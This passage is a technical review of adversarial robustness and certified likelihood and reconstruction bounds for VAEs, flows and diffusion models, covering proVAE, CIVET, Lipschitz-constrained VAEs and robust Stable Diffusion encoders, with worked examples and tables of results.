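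Salehi and colleagues' explanation is that robust training packs the codes closely together, so the decoder tends to output something normal whatever it receives. When they trained the network only on the digit 8 and gave it a 1, it reconstructed an 8, and the large error identified the 1 as an anomaly. A flow has no comparable mechanism because it gives every input its own code, and adversarial training spreads the flow's probability more widely. The autoencoder result is therefore weak evidence about Glow.

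Lo, Oza and Patel (2021), in *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection*, used a harder test, attacking autoencoder-based detectors, including VAEs, by both raising the reconstruction error of normal images and lowering that of abnormal ones. They point out that the attack in *ARAE* perturbs only normal data. Adversarial training in this setting can also perturb only normal data, because the developer has no abnormal examples. In the paper's experiments, common classifier defences, several based on adversarial training, had limited effect on such detectors.

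Lo and colleagues combined adversarial training with a filter on the latent code. At each position in the code, the filter keeps only the component along one learned direction. It then approximates the resulting map with a small number of patterns learned from normal data, which removes most of a perturbation and most of an anomaly. A classifier could not discard this much, because it depends on the details that distinguish its classes. Lo and colleagues report consistent improvements across seven detectors and eight attacks.

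A developer who has some abnormal examples can include them in training. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, attack both normal and abnormal examples during training, and report that AUROC under attack rose by 58.4% on CIFAR-10. It is unclear whether this protection extends to anomalies unlike the training examples, and *Better the Devil you Know* (2019) gives reason to doubt it. It tested image classifiers adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8. Attacks that started from unrelated images succeeded up to four times as often as attacks that started from CIFAR-10 images, whereas without adversarial training the two succeeded about equally often. The robustness was therefore partly limited to images near the training data.

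### Retraining the encoder of a VAE

Retraining only a VAE's encoder leaves the log-likelihood unchanged, but it can raise an attacked image's ELBO by narrowing the inference gap.

One example is the robust encoder that Lee and colleagues made for Stable Diffusion in 2025, although they measured image quality and not the ELBO. They fine-tuned the encoder on 100,000 pictures in about seven hours on four graphics cards. For each picture, they used ten PGD steps with a budget of 8/255 to search for a perturbation that spoiled the reconstruction. They then trained the encoder to give the perturbed picture a code that decodes to the clean one. A penalty called the originality loss kept the codes for clean pictures close to the original encoder's, so that the existing diffusion model could still use them.

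To test the result, they edited 100 pictures with and without protective perturbations and compared the two sets of edits. A lower FID means that the perturbation changed the edits less:

| Encoder | PhotoGuard | Mist | Glaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 221 | 146 | 86 |
| Retrained | 68 | 61 | 57 |

PhotoGuard, a protection tool like the other two, steers a picture's latent code towards a chosen target. Its perturbations were limited to 16/255, twice the limit used in training, so the encoder's robustness extended somewhat beyond its training conditions. But both encoders received the same protected pictures, so the table shows only that the retrained encoder resists existing perturbations. An attacker who computes new perturbations against it might do better.

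Lee and colleagues argue that adversarial training does not have to reduce quality. On clean photographs from the COCO collection, the retrained encoder's reconstructions had a PSNR of 24.5 decibels, up from 23.7, and an FID of 7.9, down from 8.8. A measure of perceptual difference got slightly worse, from 0.14 to 0.15. Part of the gain may come from further training on reconstruction error. Fine-tuning a second encoder the same way on clean photographs would show how much.

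Their other experiments suggest that the trade-off remains. Without the originality loss, PSNR on clean photographs rose further, to 26.6 decibels, but FID worsened to 15.5. Reducing the weight of the originality loss from 0.01 to 0.001 improved reconstructions of pictures protected by PhotoGuard, lowering their FID from 28 to 20, but Lee and colleagues kept the higher weight to preserve quality on clean images.

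*Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) applies similar training to the encoders of world models, which predict how an environment will change. The new encoder learns to give every perturbed version of an image the same code that a frozen copy of the encoder gives the clean image. *Improved Diffusion-based Generative Model with Better Adversarial Robustness* (2025) extends the adversarial objective to diffusion models by replacing classification error with the error in predicting noise, the quantity that AdvDM attacks.

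All these methods train against the perturbations that a search finds. *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (2025) instead trains a VAE on a bound that covers every perturbation within the budget, including those that PGD would miss.

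## Certified bounds on the score under attack

A certificate for a likelihood score is a lower bound that provably holds for every perturbation within the attacker's budget. As far as Condessa and Kolter knew, their provably robust VAE, proVAE, was the first generative model trained for such a certificate.

### Carrying an interval through the VAE

The method, interval bound propagation, comes from work on classifiers. It replaces each pixel value x with the interval from x − ε to x + ε. It then computes, layer by layer, an interval for each unit that must contain the unit's output.

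A linear layer multiplies its input v by a matrix of weights W. The program splits W into its positive entries W₊ and its negative entries W₋. If v̲ and v̄ are the lower and upper ends of the input intervals, the ends of the output intervals are

upper end = W₊v̄ + W₋v̲

lower end = W₊v̲ + W₋v̄

A unit with weights 2 and −3, whose inputs lie in [0.2, 0.4] and [0.5, 0.7], therefore has an output between 2 × 0.2 − 3 × 0.7 = −1.7 and 2 × 0.4 − 3 × 0.5 = −0.7. Convolutions follow the same rule because they are also linear. The usual activation functions never decrease, so the program applies them to both ends of the interval. A unit's output may be highest when some pixels rise and others fall, so running only the darkest and brightest permitted images through the encoder would not be enough.

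For a whole VAE, the calculation has five steps:

1. The encoder turns the pixel intervals into an interval for each latent mean μⱼ and each standard deviation σⱼ.
2. The program finds the largest possible KL term. This term is smallest at a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 and rises on either side, so its largest value always lies at an end of an interval.
3. The program draws the noise ηⱼ and computes an interval for zⱼ = μⱼ + σⱼηⱼ. The upper end uses the largest σⱼ if ηⱼ is positive and the smallest if it is negative.
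4. The decoder turns these intervals into an interval from g̲ᵢ to ḡᵢ for every pixel of the reconstruction.
5. The program adds up the largest possible squared errors, max{(xᵢ + ε − g̲ᵢ)², (xᵢ − ε − ḡᵢ)²}.

The ELBO that these pieces have to bound is

ELBO(x) = −(1/2σ₀²) E‖x − g(z)‖² + ½ Σⱼ (log σⱼ² − σⱼ² − μⱼ²) + c

where g is the decoder, σ₀² its fixed variance and c a constant. The formula printed in the paper has a plus sign before the squared error and multiplies by σ₀² instead of dividing. Taken literally, it would reward bad reconstructions. The printed formula for the final bound has a related slip, adding the smallest squared error where it should subtract the largest. Writing S for the sum from step 5 and KL_max for the result of step 2, the correct bound is

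B(x) = −(1/2σ₀²) E[S] − KL_max + c′

where the average is over the noise and c′ is another constant. For every perturbation δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

B(x) ≤ ELBO(x + δ) ≤ log p(x + δ)

If B(x) is at least α, then log p(x + δ) is also at least α. This guarantee holds even with an inference gap, because the log-likelihood is never below the ELBO.

During training, the program draws the noise once per image, which gives only an estimate of the average in B(x). A certificate for a single image would need many draws. Averages over the 10,000 test images are much more reliable because the errors of individual draws largely cancel.

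### What intervals forget

Interval bounds are valid but can be far too pessimistic. For example, a single-pixel VAE reconstructs every input perfectly if its encoder mean is 2x, its decoder outputs z/2, and its latent noise is set to zero. With x = 0.3 and a budget of 0.1, the input lies in [0.2, 0.4], the code in [0.4, 0.8], and the reconstruction in [0.2, 0.4]. The bound therefore allows an input of 0.4 with a reconstruction of 0.2, a squared error of 0.04. This can never happen because the reconstruction always equals the input, but the intervals only record the range of each value, not how the values move together.

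With σ₀² = ½, this phantom error adds 0.04 nats. On a digit with 784 such pixels it would add 31 nats, more than the ordinary VAE's entire loss on clean inputs.

Interval bounds also loosen inside the network. If a layer rotates two values by 45 degrees, the region they can occupy keeps its size, but an upright box around the rotated region has sides 1.4 times as long. Twenty such layers would widen the intervals a thousandfold.

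Training on the bound reduces the problem, because it favours weights that keep the intervals narrow. Weights can do this by making the code and the reconstruction less sensitive to the input, which probably explains part of the loss of detail in proVAE's output.

### Results for proVAE

Condessa and Kolter trained proVAE with four budgets, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The table gives averages over the test images in nats, with a budget of 0 standing for the ordinary VAE:

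| Training budget | MNIST, certified | MNIST, clean ELBO | CIFAR-10, certified | CIFAR-10, clean ELBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −28.36 | −28.36 | −76.13 | −76.13 |
| 0.01 | −36.06 | −32.35 | −111.55 | −92.74 |
| 0.02 | −39.21 | −33.97 | −132.14 | −97.39 |
| 0.05 | −44.39 | −36.78 | −193.91 | −105.17 |
| 0.1 | −54.49 | −43.41 | −296.52 | −138.55 |

Each certified value applies to attacks within that row's training budget. On MNIST at a budget of 0.1, the certificate limits the fall in average ELBO to 11 nats. When Condessa and Kolter attacked ten digits with this budget, the model's average fell by almost 9 nats, from −41.31 to −50.06. The certificate is therefore fairly tight, and even a perfect search could not have lowered the score much further. The same attack lowered the ordinary VAE's score to −113.97.

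On CIFAR-10, the guarantee at a budget of 0.1 is much weaker. The clean score is already 62 nats below the ordinary VAE's, and the certificate allows a further drop of 158 nats. However, a perturbation of 0.1 is easy to see in many photographs. At 0.01, the clean score is 17 nats below the ordinary VAE's, and the certificate allows a further drop of 19 nats.

Training with a small budget also helped against larger attacks. The score of the MNIST model trained at 0.01 fell from −31.10 to −59.08 when attacked at 0.1, a third of the ordinary VAE's drop, although its certificate doesn't cover attacks that large. On these ten digits, the ordinary VAE has the best average score if attackers alter fewer than about 5% of inputs. The model trained at 0.01 is best between 5% and 53%, and the one trained at 0.1 is best above that.

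A developer could avoid most of the drop in score on clean images by averaging the probabilities from an ordinary VAE and a proVAE, as with the two versions of Glow. The combined score is at most 0.7 nats below the better of the two ELBOs. If both models use the same decoder variance, the combined score would average at least −29.1 on clean digits, with a certified average of −55.2 at a budget of 0.1.

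Robust training also made the generated images worse. When Condessa and Kolter decoded codes drawn from the prior, the digits became less sharp as the training budget grew, and the CIFAR-10 samples became blurs.

### A bound that keeps the clean image's code

Two years before proVAE, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, derived a bound of this kind without intervals. They trained one VAE for each digit and classified an image by which VAE gave it the highest score. They used the encoders only during training, because an attacker can mislead an encoder. To score an image, they tried 8,000 random codes and improved the best one with 50 gradient steps.

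The bound rests on the argument already used for the ten attacked digits: the clean image's code is still available after the attack. If z* is the best code for a clean image x, and the perturbation has Euclidean length ε, the best score can fall by no more than

(2ε‖g(z*) − x‖ + ε²) / 2σ₀²

For a digit at distance 5 from its reconstruction, a perturbation of length 1 and σ₀² = ½, the score can fall by at most 11 nats. This limit holds for a decoder of any depth, because the argument doesn't depend on the decoder's internal structure. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the limit is the sum of (2ε|eᵢ| + ε²)/2σ₀² over all pixels, where eᵢ is the clean error at pixel i. The version Schott and colleagues published for the ℓ∞ case takes the wrong minimum.

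Their score uses a single code instead of an average over codes, so it is not strictly a lower bound on the likelihood. Keeping the clean image's whole distribution over codes fixes this. If σ₀² = ½, this gave a guaranteed average of −66 for the ten attacked digits under the ordinary VAE, which had no robust training. That is only about 12 nats below proVAE's −54.49. Under this assumption about the variance, proVAE's main benefit is that its encoder's own ELBO stays high under attack.

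A system would have to search for codes, as Schott and colleagues do, to use the ordinary VAE's guarantee. Because it receives only the attacked image, its score meets the bound only if the search finds a code at least as good as the one for the clean image.

### Certificates for reconstructions

Later work on certified VAEs mostly bounds the reconstruction. *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* (Barrett, Camuto and colleagues, 2022) limits the Lipschitz constants of the encoder and decoder. If the encoder's mean stretches distances by a factor of at most b and the decoder by a factor of at most a, a perturbation of length ε can move the reconstruction by at most abε, ignoring sampling noise. To account for the noise, the method guarantees that the reconstructions of the clean and perturbed images lie within a distance r of each other with at least a chosen probability q.

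If the encoder's standard deviations are fixed at a vector σ, the same guarantee holds for every input, for perturbations up to a length of

√((1 − q)(r/a)² − 4‖σ‖²) / b

A developer can therefore choose the level of robustness before training. To enforce the limits, Barrett and colleagues keep every weight matrix close to orthonormal, use an activation function that never stretches distances, and scale each layer's output by a fixed factor.

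The resulting guarantees are modest. Barrett and colleagues set r = 8 and q = 0.5, and found Lipschitz constants between about 5 and 10 useful. Smaller constants hurt reconstruction too much, and larger ones left the model no more robust than an ordinary VAE. With a = b = 5 and ‖σ‖ = 0.1, the formula covers perturbations of length up to 0.22, or about two levels per pixel when spread evenly over an MNIST digit. But a distance of 8 between two reconstructions corresponds to a typical change of 0.29 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. So the certificate gives a 50% chance that a nearly invisible perturbation won't transform the reconstruction. Measured robustness was better than the bounds, which Barrett and colleagues acknowledge are often loose.

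*Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (2025) introduces CIVET, which also uses intervals but handles the random code differently. The encoder's intervals describe a family of normal distributions that the attacker could produce. CIVET looks for a box in the latent space, called a support set, that contains at least 95% of the probability of every distribution in the family. If the decoder's error stays below some value everywhere in the box, it stays below that value with at least 95% probability under any permitted attack.

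In a one-dimensional example from the paper, the mean can lie anywhere between 0 and 1 and the standard deviation between 1 and 2. The hardest distributions to cover have a standard deviation of 2 and a mean of 0 or 1. The interval from −3.54 to 4.54 contains 95% of each of these, and so at least 95% of every other allowed distribution. With several latent values, the box has to be wider in each dimension. For a 32-dimensional code, each value must stay inside its interval with a probability of 99.84% to give 95% overall.

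Training uses three boxes, which cover 65%, 80% and 95% of the probability, and gives most weight to the smallest. The table shows mean squared reconstruction errors, with the budget on a scale from 0 to 1 and the larger of the average errors under two attacks in the fourth column:

| Dataset and budget | Training | Clean | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Ordinary | 0.0023 | 0.0873 | 0.1426 |
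| MNIST, 0.1 | Adversarial | 0.0025 | 0.0102 | 0.0648 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | CIVET | 0.0027 | 0.0078 | 0.0089 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary | 0.0041 | 0.0801 | 0.2098 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial | 0.0043 | 0.0173 | 0.0760 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIVET | 0.0062 | 0.0124 | 0.0153 |

On MNIST, the adversarially trained model's certified error is six times its error under attack. Some of that gap may be damage that the attacks missed, but much of it probably comes from loose intervals. CIVET closes most of the gap because its training keeps the intervals narrow. But this training raises the error on clean photographs and takes longer, at 296 minutes on CIFAR-10 compared with 45 for ordinary training and 68 for adversarial training. With only the 95% box, CIVET took 86 minutes, but its certified error rose to 0.0219.

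CIVET also had a lower certified error than the Lipschitz method in three of four comparisons. These comparisons used ℓ∞ budgets and interval bounds, which suit CIVET, whereas the Lipschitz guarantee of Barrett and colleagues is for perturbations measured by Euclidean length.

The most practical test used a VAE that predicts the state of a radio channel for mobile base stations. With an attack budget of 25% of the average signal amplitude, CIVET raised the certified signal-to-noise ratio from −2.35 to 13.88 decibels, but it lowered the ratio without an attack from 17.79 to 15.82 decibels.

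Neither CIVET nor the Lipschitz method bounds the likelihood. A perturbation could push the code far from the prior without changing the reconstruction, so the KL term could grow and the ELBO fall sharply while the certificate still held. CIVET's encoder intervals could bound the KL term, as they do in proVAE, but the ELBO also averages over the 5% of codes that may fall outside the box. If pixels and reconstructions lie between 0 and 1, those codes can add up to 0.05 to the mean squared error, more than five times the certified error on MNIST. A wider box would reduce this added error but loosen the decoder's bound.

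### Flows and diffusion models

A certificate for a flow could start from its Lipschitz constant L. *Multi-Scale Architectures Matter* (2022), a study of lossless compression with flows, uses L to derive the bound on the Gaussian term given earlier for additive flows. The paper's printed formula omits the factor L² from the part proportional to ε².

Whether the bound is useful depends on L. Suppose a flow with a standard normal code scores 3.4 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, as Glow does. With pixel values from 0 to 1, it must stretch space about a hundredfold in an average direction, so L is at least around 100. At L = 100, a one-level change to every value can lower the Gaussian term by at most 0.7 bits per dimension, which would be a valuable guarantee. At L = 1,000, the limit is 17 bits per dimension, which guarantees very little. Keeping L near 100 would require the flow to stretch every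 direction almost equally, even though photographs vary very little in many directions. *On the expressivity of bi-Lipschitz normalizing flows* (2021) studies how limits on these constants restrict the distributions a flow can represent.

*Non-Vacuous Certification of Transport MCMC via Oscillation-Controlled Normalizing Flows* (2026) builds a RealNVP with computable bounds by normalising the weights of every layer and keeping each log-scale between −c and c. This gives each coupling layer an explicit Lipschitz bound, provided the inputs stay within a bounded region, and the cap on the log-scales also limits the volume term. The paper uses these bounds to certify a sampling method, not to defend a likelihood score. The guarantee that Pope and colleagues prove for adversarial training applies only to a spherical Gaussian.

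For diffusion models, the closest result concerns classification. In *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) compute an image's ELBO under each class label and choose the class with the highest value. The ELBO averages the denoiser's output over random noise, which limits how fast the class probabilities can change with the image. The resulting certificates hold for perturbations up to a Euclidean length that averaged only 0.156 and could never exceed 0.39. A second method, which adds noise to the image before classifying it, certified the correct label for 70.7% of CIFAR-10 images against perturbations of length up to 0.5.

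These certificates guarantee that the right class keeps the highest score, but they don't rule out all the classes' ELBOs falling together. The smoothness argument could in principle limit that fall, but Chen and colleagues divide the ELBO by the number of pixel values and the number of noise levels before comparing classes. Undoing this division for a CIFAR-10 image and 1,000 noise levels would make the limit about three million times looser. The smoothing is also weakest at the lowest noise levels, where a small perturbation matters most. Published certificates for the likelihood of a deep flow or diffusion model on photographs are hard to find.

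### Attacks and models without a certificate

None of these certificates protects against into-distribution attacks, because a lower bound on the score of normal images does not limit how high an abnormal image can score. An upper bound on a VAE's ELBO would not limit the likelihood, which can be higher than the ELBO. Such a bound could still help a detector that uses the ELBO as its score, but developers would lack the abnormal examples needed to train for it.

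The guarantees also hold only within the chosen budget. Shifting a digit sideways by one pixel hardly changes its appearance, but it changes some pixels at stroke edges by almost the full black-to-white range, far more than a budget of 0.1 allows. A certificate for one norm may guarantee little under another. Changing all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.1 gives a perturbation with an L2 norm of 2.8, well above the 0.22 that the Lipschitz example covers.

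These methods do not yet scale to large models. The encoder in proVAE has two convolutional layers and a fully connected one before its output layer, CIVET's image encoder has three convolutional layers and one linear layer, and the networks of Barrett and colleagues have three layers. None of their image experiments used images larger than 32 by 32 pixels. Soleymani, Daneshmand and Hosseinpourkhoshkbari (2026) argue in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* that the Lipschitz constants of deep networks with normalisation layers, which are standard in large models, grow so quickly that certificates based on them become vacuous. Tighter calculations may not solve this, because some of the growth reflects real sensitivity to changes in the input. In their experiments on small images, perturbations that introduced directions absent from the original input lowered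 a classifier's accuracy much more than other perturbations at the same noise level.
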